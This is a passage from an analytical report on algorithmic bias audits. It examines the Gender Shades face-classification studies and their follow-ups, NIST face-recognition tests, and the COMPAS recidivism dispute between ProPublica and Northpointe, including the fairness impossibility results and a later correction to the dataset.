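| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |

The companies' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but darker-skinned women, who were 21% of the people in the test, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. The pattern varied by company. Face++ did about equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so its error rate was higher for darker skin only among women.

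With 271 darker-skinned women in the sample, chance could have moved these figures by several points. IBM's 34.7% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.347 \times 0.653 / 271}$, or about 2.9 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 40%. Microsoft's 20.8% has an interval of about 16% to 26%. Microsoft made no errors on 385 lighter-skinned men, which suggests a true rate below about 0.8%. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between these two groups, though it could easily explain why IBM did slightly worse than Face++. The intervals cover only sampling error, and members of six parliaments aren't a random sample of the world's women, so the rates elsewhere could be quite different.

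Gender Shades mislabels its accuracy figures as "positive predictive values". A positive predictive value would be the share of faces labelled female that belong to women, but the group counts show that the figures are the share of each group that the service classified correctly. For Microsoft, the paper gives 89.3% for women and 97.4% for men. If these are shares of the 567 women and 703 men, Microsoft classified 506 women and 685 men correctly, or 93.8% of everyone, which is close to the paper's overall figure of 93.7%. The actual positive predictive value for "female" is about 96.6%, since 506 women and 18 men received that label. The paper prints 96.5% under "true positive rate", so the two names have apparently been swapped. The error rates still stand, and they are better for comparing groups than positive predictive values, because they don't depend on how many men are in the dataset.

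### Photographs, skin or hair?

Differences in photo quality could have produced the same result. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were sharp and consistent and included 91 people with lighter skin. Microsoft mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of them and IBM 33.1%, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned women. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as about 10%, which is still far below 23.8%. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that differences between countries' photographs did not fully explain the gap. Even within one parliament, though, the photographs may have exposed lighter faces better, which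 they mention default camera settings tend to do.

Buolamwini and Gebru were also careful not to attribute the errors to skin tone itself. They wrote that darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. Later writers have often dropped this caution. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, attributes the errors to unbalanced training data, which Buolamwini and Gebru could not examine.

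In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2018) tested directly whether skin tone explained the errors. They rebuilt an approximate copy of the parliamentary collection and altered skin tone without changing the rest of each face. They lightened the 212 darker-skinned women by two methods and sent the pictures to IBM's service. Lightening corrected the label for only five women by one method and nine by the other. Darkening the 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors by the first method and two by the second.

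Hair length accounts for part of the gap in accuracy between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women in IBM's service. Of 33 darker-skinned women whom the service had mislabelled, 29 had short hair. It correctly labelled 75% of short-haired darker-skinned women and 92% of long-haired ones, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%, against 46%). But at either length, the service did worse on darker-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to leave out the hair, found that the gap remained, and concluded that hair was not the driver. That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not that hair had no effect on IBM's service, which was given images that included it.

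In a last experiment, they asked which parts of a face are enough for a classifier to call it female. Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with makeup. This classifier was trained on photographs of celebrities, who probably wear more makeup than most people, and the team suspected that features like these caused the unequal errors.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), by Balakrishnan and colleagues, gives hair a larger role. They generated artificial faces in which they could vary one attribute at a time, and ran them through research classifiers whose errors on the parliamentary portraits resembled those of the commercial services. The classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men, and skin tone had no consistent effect. They also noted that few lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary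 portraits had short hair, so those portraits alone can't separate the effect of hair from that of skin tone. This seems inconsistent with the IBM team's count of 46%, but the two groups probably defined short hair differently.

Both experiments suggest that skin tone is not the direct cause. The services did mislabel far more darker-skinned women, but the size of the disparity may depend on how the women in a sample wear their hair and makeup, so a figure from six parliaments may not carry over to, say, students or nurses. The remedy also depends on the cause. If a classifier has learned that women have long hair and red lips, better lighting won't help much, and the company needs training photographs of women without those features.

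### The 2018 re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about seven weeks before the press reported them. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the services again (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to about 1.5% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Overall error had also fallen, so the companies hadn't made other groups worse off in exchange.

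Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service, Rekognition, mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the service of Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.50%. Raji and Buolamwini took the contrast with the companies in the first audit as a sign that naming companies in public works. The contrast is suggestive, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so both could have been improving at the same pace from a worse start. IBM and Microsoft provided more direct evidence by referring to Gender Shades when they released their updates. Microsoft said it had retrained its service on a wider range of skin tones, genders and ages, according to VentureBeat.

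A measured error rate can depend heavily on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, counting only the answers its service gave with at least 99% confidence. The auditors, Raji and Buolamwini, counted every answer and measured 16.97%. Muthukumar and colleagues, who worked for IBM, used the service in the same month on their rebuilt collection and got 17.5%, which supports the auditors' figure.

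### Amazon's reply

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, responded for the company in January 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, his main objection was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, while police use facial recognition, which compares faces and runs on different technology. He also complained that the paper gave no confidence threshold and that Amazon had replaced the tested version in November 2018. Amazon's own test on 12,000 images had found no significant difference in gender classification across six ethnic groups. In a separate test, the company had matched parliamentary portraits against a large public set of faces at 99% confidence and got no false matches.

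Wood was right that the tasks differ, and journalists had confused them. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington technology think tank, made the same complaint about virtually all the coverage. But Raji and Buolamwini had reported errors in classifying gender, so a matching test did not address their findings. Amazon advised police to use the 99% threshold, but a sheriff's office in Washington County told the news site Gizmodo that it used no threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Twenty-six researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, then signed a letter that defended the study and urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric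 Rekognition*.

Wood's point about the new version held up best. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests run in October 2019 on software from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, using photographs of 80 celebrities. In gender classification, the gap between the best-classified and worst-classified groups was 0.50 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, or two photographs and one photograph out of the 400 in each group. These results also make it less likely that the companies had merely tuned their software to the parliamentary portraits, although celebrities are an easy test because such software has often been trained on photographs of them.

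The same test found large gaps elsewhere. Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited for gender classification, had a gap of 19.10 points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, and again did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly exposed poor performance. The results are consistent with this, but three companies are too few to prove it.

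### Classifying gender and identifying people

Identification software either compares two photographs, as when a phone unlocks, or searches a database for one face, as when police look for a suspect. It can produce a false positive, which matches two different people, or a false negative, which misses a true match. Labelling a woman as a man is a different kind of error. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) summarises work by Qiu and colleagues, who found that photographs in which software had mislabelled the person's gender were less likely than others to produce a false match and more likely to produce a missed one. A gender error is therefore a poor warning sign of the false matches that can lead to wrongful arrests.

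In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published separate evidence on identification, having tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs from government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Among algorithms from US developers, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces. In database searches, false positives were highest for African American women, but some algorithms had no such disparity, and those were also among the most accurate.

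NIST tested algorithms that developers submitted, which may differ from the finished products that police buy, and it did not investigate causes. Its study is still the better source for claims about policing because it covers far more software and people than Gender Shades and measures the error that can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Both studies found that darker-skinned women often fare worst, though the American Indian result shows that the ranking of groups can change with the task.

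The gaps remain in NIST's recent figures, and they differ greatly between algorithms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes an algorithm whose searches produced false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. Another algorithm stayed within a factor of three. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the test database, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offered more chances for a false match. The database held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, which makes the higher rate for West African women more striking.

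Buolamwini and Gebru had to rule out image quality as a cause of errors in gender classification. In face matching, its effect depends on the type of error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people can cause missed matches, but false matches occur even in excellent photographs, mainly because the two faces look alike. Better cameras would therefore do little to reduce false matches, and a developer would have to change the algorithm or its training data.

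### Later audits of commercial services

Before software can classify or match a face, it has to find one in the picture. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested how well services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google did this in May 2021. They degraded each of 66,662 photographs in 75 ways, such as adding blur, visual noise or simulated weather. The services' error rates were far below 1% on clean photographs but 7% or more on degraded ones. In one dataset, errors were about 25% more likely for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, and 60% more likely for dimly lit people than for others. In most of the datasets, error rates were higher for men's faces than for women's, the reverse of the pattern in Gender Shades. Dooley and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it agreed with the result on the clean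 photograph, so their method can't catch a face that a service missed in both versions.

IBM quit the face-recognition market in June 2020 and shut off its service. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the features that guess a person's gender, age or emotional state. The 2017 error rates for both companies therefore describe products that no longer exist, and outsiders can't repeat the test on them. People still quote these rates in the present tense. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), for example, cites the 34.7% error rate as evidence that commercial services perform poorly on women.

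Some recent gender classifiers still have large accuracy gaps. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes tests of three classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on AI-generated faces. DeepFace correctly classified at least 98.5% of the male faces. With one image generator, it correctly classified 68.7% of the women generated as "happy" and 11.3% of those generated as "unhappy". These results aren't comparable with those in Gender Shades, where accuracy was never as low as 11.3%. The faces aren't of real people, and the "true" gender is whatever the researchers typed, so some of the errors may be the generator's. The difference between "happy" and "unhappy" women does fit the earlier suspicion that such software has learned a stereotype of how women look.

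In 2019, Raji and colleagues found gaps of 29 points in age estimation. A later NIST evaluation found that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### From the error table to harm, and to policy

Buolamwini and Gebru showed a disparity on a test set about as firmly as anyone has in this field. The IBM team found the same pattern in a rebuilt collection, and no critic has offered contradictory figures for the 2017 versions. Buolamwini and Gebru also came close to showing a disparity in deployed systems, because they tested products on sale and received the same labels a customer would have received. But they didn't examine what customers did with the labels or what kind of photographs customers submit.

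*Gender Shades* did not identify anyone harmed by a wrong gender label, so the question of whether the software had caused the harm did not arise. Its example of a possible harm is a person whom police wrongly accuse after a face search, which uses matching software rather than the gender classifiers the paper tested. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, all involving misidentification. Face software has also harmed people in ways that the audit's two gender categories could not have revealed. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who couldn't log in to start work because the company's face check failed on them.

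The study influenced policy more than its place on this scale would suggest. Shankar Narayan of the ACLU in Washington state, which was seeking restrictions on face recognition, credited Buolamwini with building awareness of the problem (Insurance Journal, *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath*, 2019). San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the first cities to regulate or ban the technology. Some legislative proposals would have required audits like Gender Shades before face software could be approved. *Saving Face*, which Buolamwini and Gebru co-wrote, advised against that because a company can pass a narrow audit and still sell a product that fails on tasks the audit didn't cover.

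In June 2020, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon stopped or paused sales of face recognition to the police. They did so during that month's mass protests over racial injustice, so it is hard to say how much an audit of gender labels contributed to their decisions.

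## What did ProPublica's COMPAS analysis show, and what did the reanalyses change?

In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* that COMPAS, software used across the United States to predict future criminals, was "biased against blacks". Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had no new arrest over two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and now trades as equivant, replied that the score was equally reliable for both groups, because defendants with a high score re-offended at similar rates whether they were Black or white.

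Later researchers got similar figures for both claims from the same records. They also showed that it is hard to avoid getting both results when one group is re-arrested more often than the other. One researcher found an error in the data that both sides had missed.

### How ProPublica built the data

Unlike the gender labels that Buolamwini and Gebru checked against portraits, a COMPAS score can be checked only by finding out what the defendant did afterwards. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters did this. They chose Broward County because it is large, uses COMPAS when deciding whether to release people before trial, and is in a state with strong open-records laws.

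Most people booked into jail in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software scores them from 1 to 10 on their risk of re-offending, of violent re-offending and of missing a court date. ProPublica's reporters made a public records request to the sheriff's office and received the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches. The reporters checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 15 (3.75%).

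Northpointe's guide for practitioners says the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. The reporters therefore counted people as re-offenders if police arrested and booked them into jail within two years for a crime committed after the one that led to the score. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, and arrests for missing a court hearing. "Re-offending" in this dataset means a new arrest, whether or not the person was guilty.

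COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". For its main comparison, ProPublica merged medium and high because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. Below, a "flagged" defendant is one who scored 5 or more.

### The two tables

After removing people without enough follow-up, the reporters had 7,214 defendants. They printed a two-by-two table for each race, and the tables for Black and white defendants are side by side below.

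| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The rates follow by division.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
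| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

The false positive rates for Black and white defendants are 21 points apart, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The gap remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, leaving out medium scores. The false positive rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The score for violent re-offending had a similar gap, with rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

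The reporters also ran a regression, which estimates how race relates to the score among people alike in age, sex, criminal history, charge and later re-arrest. They concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The published coefficients show that this figure describes one profile: a man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no later arrest. In the model, such a man has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, so the Black man is only about 26% more likely to get such a score.

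### Northpointe's reply

Among the defendants COMPAS had flagged, Northpointe's statisticians found that 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. ProPublica had published the predictive values itself but treated the error rates as the evidence of bias.

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* accuses the reporters of misspecified regressions and misused error rates, which led them to "a false conclusion of racial bias". Northpointe's critique ran to 37 pages and charged them with ignoring the base rate, according to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*. The reporters denied this and said that they had accounted for the difference in re-offending. Their regression does include later re-arrest, but the false positive rates that made the headlines have no such adjustment.

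In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stake in COMPAS, took Northpointe's side more forcefully in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the standards that psychologists use for educational tests, under which a test is biased if the same score means different things for different groups. A difference in average scores isn't enough to show bias. They reanalysed 5,278 Black and white defendants from the same data and compared re-arrest rates within each COMPAS category. Among low scorers, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The rates were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. Once they accounted for the score, race added nothing statistically significant to the prediction.

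Some of Flores and colleagues' other criticisms are less convincing. They objected that the reporters had tested the re-offending scale on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had built it for people on probation or parole. But Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial, so the reporters tested the system as deployed. Flores and colleagues also objected to merging medium with high scores. They recalculated the error rates with only scores of 8 to 10 counted as high, and got almost the same result the reporters had already published. The false positive rate fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the Black rate went from about twice the white rate to nearly three times.

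They were also right to question ProPublica's claim that the score performed differently by race. ProPublica based this claim on its finding that high scorers were 3.61 times as likely as low scorers to re-offend among white defendants and 2.99 times as likely among Black defendants. The p-value for that difference was 0.0574, which is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

### Why both sides could be right

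Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two sets of figures constrain each other. Suppose a group has $N$ people and a base rate of $p$. The program correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly flags $(1-p)N \times \text{FPR}$, where FPR is the false positive rate. If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Therefore

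$$(1-p)\,\text{FPR} = p\,(1-\text{FNR})\,\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

and dividing both sides by $1-p$ gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The formula gives a false positive rate of 44.8% (1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720) for Black defendants in Broward County and 23.5% (0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523) for white defendants. Both match the direct counts.

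If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. A program can therefore have equal predictive values or equal error rates, but not both, unless it makes no mistakes. COMPAS in Broward County had roughly equal predictive values and very unequal error rates, the opposite of the pattern in the invented rental program.

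The formula also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap is associated with base rates. Replacing the Black base rate with the white one, while keeping the Black group's other two figures, lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants from 44.8% to 27.5%, which removes about 17 of the 21 points. Putting the Black base rate into the white group's figures raises the white rate from 23.5% to 38.3%, which accounts for only about 15 points. The results differ because the three factors multiply, so the base rate's share depends on the order of substitution. Across all possible orders, that share ranges from about 13 points to about 20, which is always more than half of the gap.

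This substitution assumes that a flag keeps the same predictive value when the base rate changes. If scores reflect risk accurately, a group with a higher re-arrest rate will have higher scores. A larger share of that group will then score above any given cutoff, including people who are never re-arrested.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently reached a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which covers scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 30% of the people given a 30% risk in each group re-offend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who don't re-offend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do. They proved that a score can meet all three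 conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

The proof starts from calibration, which means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who re-offend. If a share $p$ of the group re-offends, and the average score is $x$ for non-re-offenders and $y$ for re-offenders, then $(1-p)x + py = p$, which rearranges to $x/(1-y) = p/(1-p)$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be the same too, unless the scores predict perfectly, with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$.

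Neither result rules out equal false positive rates, which a court could get by using a different cutoff score for each group. In the data that Flores and colleagues analysed, flagging white defendants from a score of 5 and Black defendants only from 8 would give false positive rates of 22% and 14%, so a cutoff for Black defendants between 5 and 8 would make the two rates equal. But the flags would then have different predictive values. With cutoffs of 5 and 8, 59% of the flagged white defendants and 75% of the flagged Black defendants re-offended, so a judge would be mistaken to treat the two flags as the same warning.

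The false positive rate matters most to a defendant who won't re-offend, because it is the chance that the program flags him anyway, while the predictive value matters to a judge who has a flagged defendant in court. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged people a heavier penalty than everyone else. Among people who don't re-offend, the average difference in penalty between the races is then the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. If a flag added $5,000 to bail, Black defendants with no new arrest would face about $1,070 more on average than white defendants with no new arrest. She called this difference disparate impact, a term from US discrimination law. The gap in false positive rates also persisted among people charged only with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences.

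Even if each score carries the same risk for both races, the predictive value above a cutoff can differ, because it also depends on how far above the cutoff people score. Her paper overlooks this when she writes that the predictive value must be the same. In the data of Flores and colleagues, 46% of flagged Black defendants scored 8 or more, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants, which helps explain why predictive value was slightly higher for Black defendants. The formula is still correct, since it holds for any set of counts.

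### The two-year error

Researchers reused ProPublica's data for three years without changing it. Then Barenstein (2019), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission writing independently of his employer, plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out of the two-year dataset. He found 998 such defendants in it, all re-offenders.

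ProPublica's selection rule put too many re-offenders in its two-year dataset. The rule kept defendants who had two years of follow-up or who re-offended within two years. Someone screened in November 2014 therefore stayed in the data if police arrested him again in 2015, and dropped out if they didn't. The dataset had 3,251 two-year re-offenders instead of 2,253, an excess of 44%. Removing the extra people lowers the re-offending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

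Barenstein also published corrected tables by race, from which these rates follow.

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

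The false positive rate can't change, because it is calculated only from people who didn't re-offend and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate barely changed, because 62% of the extra re-offenders had medium or high scores, compared with 63% of the others. Predictive values fell by 8 to 11 points, and nearly half of all flagged defendants had no new arrest in the corrected data.

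The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding unchanged and slightly weakens Northpointe's. The gap in predictive value grows from about 4 points to 6, which is more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. Flags were somewhat more often wrong for white defendants than for Black defendants, so by Northpointe's measure any bias ran against white defendants.

Removing the extra re-offenders also shows that substituting one base rate for another reveals little about what causes false positive rates. The correction lowered the Black base rate by almost 9 points, but the false positive rate did not change and the predictive value fell. Base rates and false positive rates are tied together only when the predictive value stays the same. People may want a score to have a stable predictive value, but developers have to design it that way.

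Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, also hardly changed, from 65.4% before the correction to 65.8% after. But the correction makes that figure look much less impressive, because a program that predicted no new arrest for anyone would be right 64% of the time in the corrected data, compared with 55% in the original. Among white defendants in the corrected data, that program would be slightly more accurate than COMPAS, at 69.8% to 68.9%. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a risk score, since the program couldn't rank defendants by risk at all.

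Northpointe's statisticians and Flores and colleagues had used the faulty data without noticing, so some of their figures were wrong too. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the time to a new arrest and including each person for as long as the records cover them. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) takes this approach with 8,690 defendants, of whom 2,410 had a new arrest. Barenstein's calculation of this type on the full data gave a two-year recidivism rate of about 34%, close to his corrected figure.

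### Age, criminal history and simple models

COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders have to infer how it works from its scores. In ProPublica's regressions, being under 25 was a stronger predictor of a higher score than race. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged defendants to get a medium or high score, and 6.4 times as likely on the violence score.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), argued that ProPublica had misjudged the role of age. Northpointe's guide implies that the violence score changes with age in a straight line, but the Florida scores follow a curve. A regression that gets the curve wrong can attribute part of the effect of age to race if Black defendants are younger on average. Northpointe replied that the guide was an informal description for practitioners, not a full specification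 of the model. Barenstein found that ProPublica had also calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the screening date, so some people who were 23 or 24 when they were scored appear as 25 or older.

Because of these problems, the 45% figure from the regression is ProPublica's least reliable result. The problems don't affect the false positive and false negative rates, which are calculated by counting people, without modeling age.

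Rudin and colleagues also listed people who had low violence scores despite significant criminal histories. Faulty inputs to COMPAS could explain these cases, and so could records that the reporters found they had matched to the wrong people. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is correct without seeing the formula and the inputs, and Rudin and colleagues argued against secret models in courts for this reason.

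In January 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* tested whether COMPAS, whose formula is secret, predicted re-offending better than simpler methods. People recruited online read short descriptions of real Broward County defendants and predicted who would re-offend. Their pooled answers were about as accurate as COMPAS and had a similar racial gap in false positives, though the descriptions didn't mention race. A model using only age and the number of prior convictions also did as well as COMPAS.

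equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that they had no independent validation sample and that they had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Most of those questions, the company wrote, measure a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. This corrects the paper but doesn't help the company much, because if COMPAS relies on only a few inputs, it is less surprising that a model with two can match it.

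Estimates of how well COMPAS ranks people by risk have been modest. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen re-offender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-re-offender, so 50% is no better than guessing. ProPublica got 64% to 66%, and Flores and colleagues got 71%. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports 68% for a model fitted to the COMPAS score and race in about 11,000 Broward County records, and cites similar figures from studies elsewhere. Northpointe's rule of thumb treated 70% or more as satisfactory and 60% to 70% as low to moderate. Researchers were still asking in 2026 how much of this ranking simply reflects age. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the Broward County data to develop a test of whether such models do more than flag young defendants.

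### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

All these figures use arrest as the outcome, and arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. Suppose that 60% of both Black and white defendants in Broward County committed a new crime within two years, and that police arrested 86% of the Black offenders and 66% of the white ones. The data would then show base rates of about 51% and 39%, as ProPublica's table does. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the dataset can't rule it out because it doesn't record crimes that didn't lead to an arrest.

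If something like this did happen, it would undermine both sides. Some of ProPublica's false positives would be people who re-offended but weren't re-arrested, and there would be more of them among white defendants. Northpointe's similar predictive values would hold for arrests but not for crimes. Flores and colleagues first write that different re-arrest rates describe both defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system. Later they treat the rates as evidence of "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which arrest records alone can't establish.

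Policing can distort the score as well as the outcome, because the score uses prior arrests. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 3% of people in each of two groups are violent, and the violent people have similar records. Police watch one group more closely, so more of its non-violent members acquire the risk factors that the program looks for. The program's predictive value is then above 50% in the less-policed group and 11% in the other.

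Violent crime is harder to predict because it is rarer. In ProPublica's table for the violence score, 736 of 6,454 defendants (11.4%) had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with only 20% of flagged defendants. The reporters called this "remarkably unreliable". For a flag to be right half the time at that base rate, it would have to be nearly eight times as common among violent re-offenders as among everyone else. COMPAS flags were only 1.9 times as common, so even a much better score would be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

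### One county as a general benchmark

ProPublica put its data online so that others could check its work, and nobody could have found the two-year error otherwise. The files became a standard test for fairness methods, and Barenstein thought they might be the most widely used dataset in the field. He also listed problems he left uncorrected. The reporters had dropped the last 756 people on the list for no stated reason, there were unusually few screenings in June and July 2013, and the records may miss people who moved out of Florida.

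Researchers often ignore these problems when they use the COMPAS data as a convenient test for a new algorithm. *tensorFM* (2026) includes the data among its benchmarks and describes the outcome as whether a person "re-offended", without mentioning arrest. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) calls the outcome re-arrest, and uses 6,172 of the defendants to test how fairly language models classify people. ProPublica's sample of that size has a re-offending rate of 45.5%, so the sample evidently includes the extra re-offenders that Barenstein had identified five years earlier.

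*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* uses a file of 4,743 people, 17.3% of whom re-offended violently. According to Barenstein, the file leaves out everyone whose new arrests were all for non-violent crimes, when it should have counted them as people who didn't re-offend violently. The omission inflates the base rate and makes the violence score look more useful than it was, so corrected data would strengthen the paper's case that rare violence is hard to predict. The paper uses the dataset only as an illustration and says that one historical dataset can't represent every modern deployment.

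Broward County's records can show that a formula or an error-rate calculation works on real people. They are much weaker evidence about which fairness method a court in another state should adopt, because base rates, policing and the use of scores differ from place to place.

### Which claims survived

ProPublica's error rates have held up. Northpointe didn't dispute the counts, Flores and colleagues found the same pattern at two different score thresholds, and Barenstein's correction of the faulty cutoff left the false positive rates unchanged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) still gave the original figures and concluded that both sides had been right. The faulty cutoff barely affected the false positive and false negative rates quoted there.

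The headline claim that COMPAS is biased against Black people assumes that a fair score must wrongly flag people who don't reoffend at the same rate in each race. Many people accept that premise, but the data can't prove it, and there is also a reasonable case for Northpointe's rival standard. Two other claims are much weaker. The claim that race raised a defendant's score by 45% depends on how the model treats age, and the claim that the score worked differently by race depends on a borderline p-value.

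Northpointe's claim that COMPAS had similar predictive values for Black and white defendants was approximately right, though only for arrests. The company was wrong to suggest that, because base rates differed, ProPublica had misinterpreted the disparity in errors. Base rates help explain why Black defendants with no new arrest had been flagged more often than white defendants with no new arrest, but the flagged defendants still carried the higher score.

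ProPublica came closer to documenting harm than Gender Shades did, because it measured a disparity in the scores that a deployed system gave real defendants. Angwin and colleagues also named individuals, including Bernard Parker, whom COMPAS rated high risk, and Dylan Fugett, whom it rated low risk. To show that the score harmed Parker, they would have needed evidence that a judge treated him differently because of it.

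## When can a measured disparity be traced to harm done to people?

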